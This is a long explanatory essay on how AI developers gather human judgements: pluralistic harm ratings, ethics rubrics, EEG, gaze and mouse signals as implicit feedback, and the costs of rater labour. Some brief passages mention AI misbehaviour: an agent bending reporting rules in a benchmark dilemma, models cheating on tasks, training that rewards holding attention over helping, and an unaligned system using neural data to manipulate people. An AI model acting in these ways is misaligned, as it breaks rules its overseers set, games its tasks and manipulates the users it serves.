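The raters were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. They earned $15 an hour, or about 11 cents a rating, and typically took 65 minutes. Each rating was a number from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of 100. Raters scored everything else according to their own values. They also answered questions about their age, politics, education, moral outlook and experience of abuse online.

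These traits predicted some of the disagreement. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But the raters' traits accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with about 27 per cent for features of the request. A developer who hires a panel with the right mix of ages and political views would therefore capture only a little of what makes people differ.

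A person's own earlier answers were more useful for predicting their judgements. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one rater's scores for 100 requests and asked it to predict her scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points. When they showed it the average scores of all the raters instead, the error was 25 points, barely better than the 26 points with no scores.

Keeping every answer also means keeping the careless ones. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of the requests. All the raters lived in the United States and worked in English, so the dataset measures disagreement among Americans only.

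### A white lie in both designs

A worker might describe the earlier case of the dull novel this way: "I told my friend that her dull novel was wonderful, because she was nervous about sending it to agents." Suppose that 60 per cent of people would call this wrong.

Under the main ETHICS rule, five labellers see each sentence and at least four must agree for it to be kept. If 60 per cent of the public would call a sentence wrong, and the labellers are a random draw from the public, the chance that at least four call it wrong is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 34 per cent. The chance that at least four call it acceptable is about 9 per cent. Out of 100 such sentences, about 57 would be discarded, 34 would enter the dataset as wrong and nine as not wrong.

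The filter removes most disputed cases but lets many through, and these look as certain as any other item. A white lie that happened to draw four stern labellers gets the same label as a burglary. The 95 per cent rule for Reddit posts is much harder to pass by luck because it requires at least 100 votes.

Nearly all similar but less divisive sentences would be kept. Almost everyone would judge "I told my friend that her novel was wonderful so that she would lend me money" to be wrong and "I told my friend which scene I liked best" to be fine. A model trained on these two would learn that it is wrong to flatter someone for money and fine to offer sincere praise. This is useful to learn, but a user who asks about her friend's novel probably knows it already.

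Now suppose 100 people rate the wrongness of the original sentence from 0 to 100, as in PluriHarms, and the researchers store every answer. If 60 people choose numbers near 70 and 40 choose numbers near 20, the average is about 50, which nobody chose. With the individual answers, a developer can see the two camps and train the model to tell the user that people are divided. She can also check whether the lenient 40 excuse other white lies or only this one.

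But a rating still doesn't show why the rater chose it. Two raters might both answer 70, one because she thinks friends should not lie to each other and the other because the friend is about to embarrass herself in front of literary agents. If the book had already been printed, and honesty could no longer improve it, the first rater would probably still say 70, but the second might say 10. A model trained only on ratings of the original sentence would have no way to predict this, however many people had rated it.

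### Paying for the reasons

For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) paid 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics grade the reasoning, not the verdict. In some dilemmas, a person asks for advice, for instance about whether to eat an unappealing meal cooked by a friend. In others, an AI has to act by itself. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

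Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in all. A criterion might be that the answer identifies everyone affected, explains how two duties bear on each other, or avoids recommending something illegal. Its author gives it a weight from −3, for something that badly damages an answer, to +3, for something essential. A second expert then reviews the rubric and can add or edit criteria. For the novel, an answer might earn points for noticing that the friend can still revise the book before she sends it out, the fact that led the two raters to different judgements.

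A rubric can implicitly favour one verdict by listing more of the considerations on that side. The team tested for this with 30 of the dilemmas. One group of experts wrote strong arguments for one conclusion, and another group wrote strong arguments for the opposite one. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not significant. The test was small, but the result is encouraging. Good essays by experts earned only about half of the maximum score, which also shows how demanding the rubrics are.

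In their written-out reasoning, the models tested in 2025 met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about explaining how competing considerations fit together. The largest model in a family often did not score highest, perhaps because smaller models wrote out more of their steps and so met more criteria.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attributed much of this to the test. A philosopher writing a rubric tries to list everything that matters, but a good answer to a question may reasonably leave things out. They therefore asked models to write rubrics too. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the same models' ordinary answers. Even in cases chosen to favour the philosophers, considerations found only in the models'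 rubrics outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one.

They also judged that 44 per cent of the human experts' rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

That is a large correction, and it should worry anyone who treats an expert's rubric as final. The coverage result is harder to interpret. A three-billion-parameter model, whose ordinary answers scored 54 per cent, wrote rubrics that covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, close to the figures for far more capable models. Either listing moral considerations is easy or the automated judge accepted loose matches. In both cases, we learn little from the list about whether a model can weigh the items on it. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing and weighing are separate skills. But if models can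 already draft the list, experts' time may be better spent on the weights.

Members of the public can supply reasons for ethical judgements, as philosophers can. In CoVal, an experimental dataset released by OpenAI, they write rubrics for prompts that touch on values, describing what they want a model to do and avoid in each case. The aim is to find out which values are behind a disagreement, for example when one person wants guidance and another wants neutrality.

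### Clear cases or hard ones

One argument for filtering by consensus is that a model that gets easy questions wrong is dangerous, however well it answers hard ones. Delphi's history supports this. People were shocked by its answers to questions about genocide and race, on which almost any group of labellers would have agreed. The Norm Bank had too few examples of that kind, and adding more of them helped. Disagreement between labellers can also come from a misread sentence or an unfamiliar idiom, and a consensus rule removes such items without anyone having to investigate each one.

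Which cases count as clear depends on who labels them. Five American labellers might all see nothing wrong with "I ate with my left hand at my friend's house in Delhi", while five Indian labellers might all call it rude. The item would pass the agreement filter as unambiguous in both groups, but with opposite labels. The filter can't detect this because it only measures agreement within the group that the researchers hired.

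Hendrycks and colleagues checked their commonsense labels in India by having ten workers there label each short test example. The majority matched the existing label 93.9 per cent of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches were misunderstandings. This is good evidence that the judgements on these items are widely shared. But English speakers in the West had already written and filtered the items, so the check could not show what Indian workers would have thought of the discarded ones, or which scenarios they would have written themselves.

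Filtering also leaves a model with no examples of controversy. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters had split roughly evenly, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish them from clear ones. The three models they tried scored 56, 58 and 69 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Those models are now very old, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found a related weakness in newer ones when it compared them with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched human judgements where most people agreed. Where people were divided, which is also where someone is most likely to want advice, the models failed to reproduce the spread of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

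In 2020 a language model could not reliably tell a harmless act from a cruel one, so a large set of clear cases was worth buying. Models have since learned most of this from general training, and another 100,000 clear cases would probably teach them very little. Contested cases and the reasons behind them are now worth more, even though each item costs more to collect.

A developer who buys ethical judgements still has to decide what the model should do, such as whether to help a user who asks how to open a lock with household objects. Li and colleagues favour adapting to each person's view of harm. This makes sense for crude jokes or upsetting subjects, where the user bears most of the risk. It makes less sense for the lock request, because the person most at risk is whoever lives behind the door, and a burglar's ratings would be a poor guide to what that person would accept.

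## Labels linked to gaze, heart rate and brain activity

Demonstrations, comparisons, rubrics and ethical labels all require someone to state a judgement. A few researchers have tried to collect judgements without asking for them, by recording people's gaze, heart rate or brain activity while they read. The researchers call this implicit feedback, in contrast to explicit feedback such as a click or a rating.

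The contractor who chose between two replies about a friend's dull novel clicked after reading both, so her click doesn't show which sentence decided the matter. A recording would run while she read. If her brain activity changed sharply just after she read the advice to call the book "wonderful", the developer would know which word to look at. Her reaction would be involuntary, so it would be harder to fake than a click. It would also take no extra effort, which matters most for ordinary users. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

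In 2018, before today's chatbots, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor at Microsoft measured the pulse of people driving in a simulator and trained a neural network to predict, from the view ahead, how a driver's pulse would respond. They used its predictions as an extra reward for a simulated car, which then learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning. Pulse suited this task because a driver's pulse jumps mainly in response to danger. It would be harder to interpret as a label for text, since a reader's pulse might quicken because a reply is offensive, funny or exciting.

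### From sensor to label

The electrodes in an EEG cap pick up small voltages from large groups of neurons. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) used 64 electrodes with conductive gel and sampled each one 500 times a second. Blinks, muscles and mains electricity produce voltages too, so researchers filter the recording and check how much of the signal comes from the brain.

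Researchers then have to match the recording to the text. The easiest way is to show one word at a time, so that the timing shows which word the person was reading. For ordinary reading, an eye tracker has to record this. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used recordings that combined EEG with eye tracking. It divided the EEG according to how long the reader's eyes rested on each word, which gave 840 numbers per word.

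Heads, brains and webcams differ, so the system usually needs calibrating for each person. The rater does a practice task in which the researchers know, or ask her, what she thinks of each item, and software learns which signals go with which opinions. Gherman and Zander write that current systems still need a lengthy calibration for every person, task and type of electrode.

A classifier turns the signals into a label. Gherman and Zander's classifier used the average voltage at each of 64 electrodes in 12 windows of 50 milliseconds, starting 200 milliseconds after a word appeared. This gave 768 numbers per word. The classifier multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results, and assigned the word to one of two categories depending on whether the total passed a threshold. Training meant finding the weights that best separated the two categories.

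The developer can then use the label like any other. A program can compare a reader's decoded reactions to two texts and record the higher-scoring text as her choice, or it can convert the estimated probability of a bad reaction into a reward. But developers still need explicit judgements, even if implicit feedback lets them collect fewer, because the classifier has to learn from labelled examples, and those labels usually come from people pressing buttons.

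### A strong reaction, for or against

Gherman and Zander tested whether EEG could detect a reader's reaction to a single word. They showed people 16 news clips, each about a minute long, on immigration, racism, gender equality or LGBTQ rights. After each clip, participants read ten statements that they believed were YouTube comments by strangers. The researchers had written the statements themselves so that the last word determined the moral stance. The statements after a report on the oppression of women in Iran included one that women who don't cover their heads should be "imprisoned" and another that women in Iran deserve more "independence". Participants pressed a key to indicate whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

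A second task used 160 factual claims, half of them false, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy." Again, the last word determined whether the claim was true. The two tasks, plus a third that the researchers kept for a later study, took each person about three and a half hours in total.

Eighteen people took part. The researchers excluded one who had not fully followed an instruction and four whose eye-tracking data was too noisy for the later study, leaving 13. They trained a separate classifier for each person on 80 per cent of that person's data and tested it on the rest. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

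| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy during calibration | Accuracy on held-out data | People above chance during calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally charged and neutral words | 78% | 76% | 13 of 13 |
| False and true statements | 66% | 62% | 12 of 13 |
| Moral agreement and disagreement | 49% | 52% | 1 of 13 |

The first result probably doesn't measure moral reaction alone. The charged words always came at the end of a sentence, after a short pause, while the neutral ones, such as "should" and "concept", came from the middle. The charged words were also more emotional and did more to determine what the sentence meant. Any of these differences could have helped the classifier. Gherman and Zander acknowledge this and regard telling agreement from disagreement as the more direct test of moral processing. In that test, both kinds of word came last and determined the meaning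 of the sentence, and the classifier did no better than chance.

Earlier studies had found differences between the brain's average responses to acceptable and unacceptable statements. Averaging over many words and readers can reveal a difference far too small to see in a single response, but a developer who wants a label for each word has only one response per word. A previous attempt to classify single words, using data from two of those studies, also failed. Gherman and Zander had only about 370 held-out responses for this test across all 13 people, so they could have missed a weak signal, and a better classifier might find one. They would probably have detected a signal as strong as the one for moral words.

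This failure is serious for anyone who hopes to read values from the brain. The contractor might react strongly to the advice to call the novel "wonderful" because she is appalled by the lie or because she is touched by the kindness. Training will make the model more honest if the developer interprets her reaction as disapproval, but more flattering if he interprets it as approval.

Suppose everyone prefers Reply B to Reply A, but each label is correct only with probability p. Under the usual Bradley-Terry training, a reward model fits the labels best when it scores B above A by log(p / (1 − p)). That gap is about 1.3 when p is 0.78. When p is 0.5 the gap is zero, so the reward model would learn to score honesty and flattery equally, however many labels the developer collected.

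Weak labels are much better than labels that are no more accurate than chance. If each label is right 64 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of 25 labels will be right about 93 per cent of the time. If each label is right only half the time, the majority will also be right only half the time.

Gherman and Zander suggest that a chatbot might also use a detector of moral salience to identify topics that are sensitive for a particular user and change its tone. A developer could use the detector to choose which passages to ask a contractor about, and she could then explain her reaction in words.

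The error signal has a built-in direction, since people generally want fewer errors. But a reader who believes a false statement has no reason to react to it as an error. The researchers chose obvious facts and removed the roughly 6 per cent of statements that a participant had marked as uncertain or judged differently than expected. Readers often miss the most harmful errors in a chatbot's answer.

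The participants were also unusually alike. All were students at one German university, and Gherman and Zander invited only applicants with very good English and below-average scores on four questionnaires about social hierarchy, racism, attitudes to gay people and sexism. The researchers could then predict fairly well which comments each person would accept. That should have made agreement and disagreement easier to separate, but the researchers still could not do it. If a later version works on a similar group, it will have learned the reactions of people with one moral outlook.

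### Satisfied and dissatisfied brains

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict this, since both used EEG to tell satisfied people from dissatisfied ones about 81 per cent of the time.

*Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* (Park, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 people read 50 AI-written answers. The researchers chose the 25 most satisfying and 25 least satisfying answers from a larger set rated by online volunteers. Participants saw each answer for 12 seconds, then rated it from 1 to 5. The classifier had to distinguish answers that a participant found very satisfying from those they found very dissatisfying. This test used only 796 of a possible 1,500 readings and left out the lukewarm reactions that would be common in practice.

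The researchers pooled everyone's measurements before dividing them into training and test sets, so the classifier was tested on people whose data had also been used to train it. Since everyone read the same 50 answers, the training data also included measurements from other people reading the same text. The classifier could have learned to recognise how people read a particular answer, perhaps because of the answer's length or layout, without learning much about satisfaction. Park and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in people and call the result a demonstration of feasibility, not an estimate of how well the method would work in real use.

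They also compared average brain activity. Very satisfying answers went with more slow-wave activity on both sides of the head, starting four to eight seconds into reading. Very dissatisfying answers went with less fast-wave activity on the right side during the first four seconds. These differences were moderate and spread over several seconds, so they could not show which word had pleased or annoyed the reader.

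In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 130 AI-generated images each, alongside the prompts that had produced them. Participants marked each image as satisfactory or not, then immediately judged it again. The researchers dropped any image on which the two answers differed, because ambivalence would not produce a clear brain signal. This left only the clear cases, as filtering ethical labels by consensus does.

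The results may be compatible, because many of the prompts set requirements that anyone could check, such as seven ice cubes and three coins. Dissatisfaction with a picture that shows six ice cubes instead of seven is close to noticing an error, which EEG had already detected to some extent in Gherman and Zander's study. It differs from moral disagreement with a comment that one has fully understood.

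Zhang and colleagues then built a system that used the classifier to decide when to replace an image. If the classifier labelled a viewer dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system made a new image, up to a fixed number of attempts. The share of GPT-4o's images that satisfied viewers rose from 65 to 92 per cent. But the main comparison was with the first attempt, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the EEG and how much from trying again. The system was intended for people who have lost the ability to speak or type, for instance through motor neurone disease. Even an unreliable yes or no could be valuable to them, whereas contractors who can use a mouse can give their answer directly.

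### What people do with the mouse

Mouse movements can also provide a signal. Chang and colleagues built a website where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose a Wikipedia topic that interested them and put at least three questions about it to one or two language models. The site recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the workers' webcams to estimate which character of the answer they were looking at. Before starting, workers had to fit their heads inside a green box on-screen and look at calibration points until the estimates were at least 70 per cent accurate. The researchers later removed workers who had barely looked at the answers or had written poor summaries of what they had learned. The final dataset has 1,336 exchanges from 59 people.

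For 695 of these exchanges, the worker had compared two answers side by side. Reward models given only the text predicted her choice about 55 per cent of the time, regardless of their size. The answers came from capable models and rarely contained mistakes that a newcomer to the topic would notice, so the text gave little basis for predicting her choice. Adding features from the gaze and mouse recordings raised accuracy to 64 per cent. Without the gaze data, accuracy was 63 per cent, and without the mouse data it was 61 per cent.

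The 64 per cent is probably slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all their data, including the examples they later used for testing. With all the features, the figure was 61 per cent. That is still better than the text-only models. The direction of the link is also now clear, because the classifier learned from workers' explicit choices which behaviour tends to go with liking an answer. People usually spent longer on the answer they preferred and read further into it.

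Mouse data was informative largely because people have to scroll through long answers. With short answers, they could leave the pointer anywhere, so gaze became more useful. Reading habits varied a great deal: some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some hardly read at all. On average, people also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. If a developer treated reading time as a direct measure of quality, the page layout would bias the results, and collecting more data would not remove that bias.

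Chang and colleagues next used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of chosen and rejected replies and needs no separate reward model. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Labels from a text-only reward model improved the average score by 0.12 points, and labels based on text and mouse features improved it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. The researchers suspect the system fitted noise in the webcam data.

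The workers' explicit choices produced a gain of only 0.11 points. But the predicted labels came with a confidence score, which allowed the training to give more weight to clear cases, and the explicit choices did not. Asking workers how sure they were might have closed much of the gap, so the result doesn't show that mouse movements are a better guide to preferences than explicit choices.

The models trained on mouse-based labels wrote answers about 11 per cent shorter than before, although training on reading time might be expected to favour longer answers, which take longer to read. But this was a single round of training on answers that people had already read. Over many rounds, a developer would have to keep showing new answers to new readers, and a model might still learn to hold their attention without helping them.

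### Training on decoded brain activity

Harada and Oseki went as far as training a language model with EEG data. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews and trying to work out whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers paired the sentences and counted a positive one as preferred to a neutral or negative one. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to pick the preferred sentence in each pair.

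The model was right 79.3 per cent of the time with the text alone and 82.9 per cent of the time with the text and the EEG. When the researchers replaced the EEG with random numbers, accuracy fell to 75.4 per cent, which suggests that the recordings contained some relevant information. The text-only result is a form of AI feedback, so adding the brain data improved on AI feedback by 3.6 percentage points.

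They used the decoded labels to train GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, to write more positive reviews. On a matched set of 506 pairs, this worked about as well as training on human ratings. Given the opening "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", the trained model continued with "Absolutely!" and some praise for the players of a great team.

The experiment demonstrates the method, but it uses "preference" in an odd sense. The 12 readers never said they preferred the positive sentences, and a film lover may well enjoy a scathing review more than a gushing one. The decoder learned to recognise the tone of a sentence, with some help from the brain activity of people who were trying to identify that tone. The experiment could not test whether the decoder could learn what a reader values.

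Robotics researchers have a clearer target, because dropping a can is plainly a mistake. When people see a machine make a mistake, their EEG often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and move it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. A classifier estimated the probability p of an error response, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p, which Kim combined with rewards and penalties from the task.

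Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm rewarded only for finishing the task, and penalised for collisions, never succeeded. One with a carefully hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54 per cent. The classifier was 70 to 90 per cent accurate for most people, so the arm learned despite many classification errors.

However, the brain signals were recordings from an earlier experiment, in which 12 people had watched a real robot do something else. Kim replayed these recordings while nobody watched the arm, so the software must have determined when to replay an error response and when to replay a normal one. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from a noisy brain signal that arrives at the right moments. It does not show whether a person watching the arm would have produced the signal at those moments, or would have reacted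 in much the same way to a bad grip and a passing noise.

### Brain data and value learning

Some people interested in AI safety have hoped to get much more from brain recordings than labels for film reviews. Long (2021) sets out the case in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*. A brain-computer interface records brain activity and sends it to a computer. Long asks whether these recordings could improve existing alignment methods, and sets aside grander ideas such as making people more intelligent or merging them with machines.

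He describes three possibilities. A model could learn to imitate a person's brain activity along with her words, in the hope that it would come to think about the words as she does. Someone judging an AI's work could give a richer signal of approval than yes or no. In value learning, where a system tries to infer what people want from what they do, brain data could rule out some of the many sets of values that would explain the same behaviour. *WBE and DRL*, on the website of the essayist Gwern, proposes something similar with eye tracking. Where people look while driving shows which parts of the scene matter, so a network that learns to imitate their gaze doesn't have to work this out from scratch.

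The podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* expresses the same hope more strongly, suggesting that AI could understand what people truly value much better if it had access to their brain signals. Its guest, Thorsten Zander, is one of the two researchers behind the moral judgement experiment. He coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for devices that read a person's mental state without any effort from the person, and he co-founded Zander Labs, which works on them.

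In Long's post, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asks how much meaningful data someone wearing such a device would produce in half an hour, compared with someone typing. The later experiments allow a rough answer. Gherman and Zander's equipment recorded 32,000 numbers a second. But if the two categories are equally common, a label that is right 76 per cent of the time carries only about 0.2 bits of information, compared with one bit for a perfectly reliable yes or no. At 62 per cent, the accuracy for factual errors, it carries about 0.04 bits. A contractor who deliberately presses a key gives the developer more information than either of these labels, and she can also type a sentence explaining her choice.

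EEG measures the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons through the skull. Electrodes inside the brain record far more detail, but they require surgery, which few contractors would accept. A commenter on Long's post suggests that a better device might score a reply on many scales at once, such as approval, disgust, excitement and humour, which few people could do by introspection. Someone would still have to work out which pattern of activity corresponds to which reaction, probably by asking people. Long wonders whether brain data would be much better than having people rate things from 1 to 10.

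Even a perfect measurement of a person's reactions would not show whether the person endorses them. A man raised to find gay couples distasteful may flinch when he sees two men kiss, and believe that the flinch is a prejudice he ought to lose. He can give his considered view if asked for a rating, whereas an EEG cap would record the flinch. Involuntary signals are attractive because people can't easily fake them, but this also means people can't correct them. Stated preferences can shift with the wording of a question, but the person has at least had a chance to think.

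Another commenter on the post points out that more data about people does not automatically make an AI system safer, and with some current designs it might lead the system to do things nobody wants. A good method of value learning should come with an argument for why its results improve as the data grows, and the commenter thinks work on that is needed before brain data can help much. Without a theory of how to get from a person's conflicting impulses to what she values, a detailed record of those impulses mostly adds more conflicts to resolve.

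The pseudonymous writer niplav goes further in a reply to *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* (2023), arguing that the difficulty is making an AI system pursue any chosen goal at all, not a lack of information about human values. Current models give this view some support, because they can describe common moral opinions fairly well but still sometimes cheat on tasks. niplav also warns against giving an unaligned system access to people's neural states, which could presumably help it manipulate them.

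Gel electrodes also need a laboratory and a technician, and calibration takes time the contractor could have spent labelling. Ordinary comparisons don't have these requirements. Mouse data is easier to collect than the other signals, because any website can record it at almost no cost.

That ease is also a reason for concern. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent, and Zhang and colleagues call for safeguards against decoding private thoughts and feelings without authorisation. A contractor who needs the work may not feel free to refuse the cap. In the European Union, the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from their bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. Gherman and Zander think it is unclear how decoding mental states could comply with the Act. A developer could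 argue that detecting a factual error is not detecting an emotion, but this would be harder to argue about moral outrage.

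## What the data costs, and when AI feedback is the better buy

Labels that need no electrodes still need people's time, and time is most of what a developer pays for. When raters judge a fixed set of items, the developer can estimate the labour cost in advance:

labour cost = items × raters per item × hours per label × hourly rate ÷ share of labels accepted

The last term covers labels that the developer pays for and then discards, perhaps because a rater misread the question or clicked at random. If the developer discards one label in five, it has to buy 125 to get 100 usable ones.

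Suppose a developer wants five raters to judge each of 100,000 moral dilemmas like the one about the friend's dull novel. Each judgement takes two minutes, and the developer rejects one in five. To get 500,000 usable judgements, it has to buy 625,000, which take about 20,800 hours. At $20 an hour, the labour costs about $417,000. At $111 an hour, an average that Mercor published for its experts in 2026, it costs $2.3 million. Neither figure includes the vendor's fee or the developer's own staff.

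The time per label matters as much as the hourly rate. PluriHarms raters spent about 26 seconds on each request, and at that speed the $20 version would cost only $90,000. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), six people made 8,150 judgements of German TikTok comments in a total of 26 paid hours, or about 11 seconds each. But half of those comments had 14 words or fewer, whereas a dilemma takes a paragraph to describe, so a rater who answers one in 11 seconds probably hasn't read it.

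A developer can also save money by using fewer raters. With one rater per dilemma, the cost falls to about $83,000, but the developer can't tell disputed cases from clear ones. OpenAI made this trade-off for InstructGPT by collecting only one contractor's judgement on most comparisons.

### What raters earn

A rate of $20 an hour is realistic for general work in the United States. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants based on job listings and salary websites, puts the average at $31 an hour in early 2026. It lists ranking and evaluating answers without special expertise as entry-level work paying $12 to $25. Licensed professionals and people with advanced degrees can expect $75 to $200 or more. At the top of the market, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

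Experts are expensive because they already have well-paid jobs. One physician told the magazine Fast Company that his hourly rate at Mercor matched his pay as a doctor. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told the magazine that AI developers wanted three to four times as much expert work as the company could supply. Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn from training AI") reports both remarks.

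The same article is one source of the $111 average, which it took from Mercor's page for experts in September. Foody gave Fast Company a figure of about $125. By late November, Mercor's home page showed an "average contracted rate" of $90. These averages may cover different months or different groups of people. A contracted rate is also the rate people agreed to, so average pay per hour worked could be higher or lower. At $90, the labour cost for the dilemmas would fall from $2.3 million to about $1.9 million.

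Pay also varies widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' advertised rates for jobs open to people in the United States. In early December 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

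Some people earn far less than any of these rates. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported in April that a company was recruiting Swedish-speaking data labellers by promising at least €26 an hour. But workers on LinkedIn described pay of as little as €3, according to Dagens PS. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common such pay is.

Advertised rates can overstate earnings because contractors don't get paid for all their time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the workers' problems. Bianet describes a project in which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and contractors lost their pay for tasks that ran over. A contractor on $40 an hour who spends 20 minutes on a task with a 15-minute limit earns $30 an hour if the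 client pays only for the 15 minutes, and nothing if the client doesn't pay for late work.

This also affects the last term of the formula. A developer that refuses to pay for the fifth of labels it rejects lowers its bill only by shifting that cost to the raters, who may rush or leave in response.

### What the client pays

Clients pay more than contractors receive because the vendor takes a share. In Mercor's first deal, a client paid $500 a week for a software developer, and Mercor passed on about 70 per cent (Fortune, 2025). Contractors have since received a similar share, 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor bills, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Hakimi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which charged a fee of one third on top of the raters' pay, so the raters received 75 per cent of the total.

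If other vendors take about the same share as Mercor, the 100,000 dilemmas would cost:

| Hourly pay | Who earns about this much | Contractors receive | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | A general rater in the United States | $417,000 | $595,000 to $694,000 |
| $31 | The average AI trainer, early 2026 | $646,000 | $923,000 to $1.1 million |
| $90 | Mercor's average, November 2026 | $1.9 million | $2.7 million to $3.1 million |
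| $111 | Mercor's average, September 2026 | $2.3 million | $3.3 million to $3.9 million |

The vendor's share pays for finding and vetting contractors, for running the projects and, increasingly, for AI. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

The vendor's share also explains why revenue figures can be misleading. Mercor publishes gross revenue, which is everything clients pay, including the money that goes straight to contractors. The Information reported from Mercor's financial documents that this came to $614 million in the first half of 2026, with 91 per cent from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion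 Each* quotes Foody's 10 November post on X, which said the company had reached $3 billion a year. Foody got that figure by multiplying the latest month's gross sales of $250 million by 12.

Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to its website. If they still receive 60 to 70 per cent of sales, monthly sales of $250 million would mean payouts of $5 million to $6 million a day, so either the website is out of date or the contractors' share has fallen.

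Contractors earn less on average than their hourly rates suggest. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that 30,000 people share the $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. Many contractors presumably work for Mercor alongside another job or between projects.

Surge AI is another large vendor, like Mercor. It supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue without taking venture capital, and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Fast Company as reported by Dagens PS.

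### The developer's own time

A developer that pays a vendor still needs its own staff. In the summer of 2022, two recent graduates explored founding an organisation to supply human data to alignment researchers. They interviewed about 15 of these researchers, most of whom already depended on such data for their work, and asked how much time and effort it took them.

One person at OpenAI estimated that about 60 per cent of the *WebGPT* team's effort went into collecting data. The share didn't change much after weighting for each person's skill, so the work had not simply fallen to junior staff. OpenAI used Surge mainly to find contractors, while its own researchers built the interfaces and managed the project. A very small fraction of the contractors produced most of the data, and the team struggled to get consistent hours from the best ones. One researcher said that explaining an idea reliably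 was often more work than doing the task himself.

Another team had recently spent a month writing test questions, screening raters and revising instructions. A researcher on the team thought an outside organisation might have cut this to as little as a day, and said the team would pay about three times its current rate for much better data.

The founders still dropped the plan. None of the researchers described human data as an urgent bottleneck that they would work hard to fix. Those who had used Surge were mostly satisfied, and the researcher who offered to pay triple had not yet tried it. Larger developers already had in-house data teams or were building them. Someone at OpenAI also doubted that such a company could make a profit, because each project would need several full-time staff and there were few customers. The founders thought that even if things went better than expected, they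 would have about ten people and a handful of projects after five years.

Much of the difficulty also seemed to be inherent in the work, because researchers discover what they want by looking at what contractors produce, rewriting the instructions and trying again. An outside company can make each round faster, but the researcher still has to read the results and decide what is wrong with them.

The founders had expected the wider industry to grow quickly, but they decided against a small company serving only alignment researchers. Mercor, which began in 2023, grew by selling expert work to developers of commercial models, and reached $3 billion in annualised sales a little over four years after these interviews. Its success in that market doesn't necessarily mean the founders missed their chance. Fifteen interviews can't establish how much demand there was, but the founders asked what people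 had bought and done, which is better evidence than general enthusiasm for the idea.

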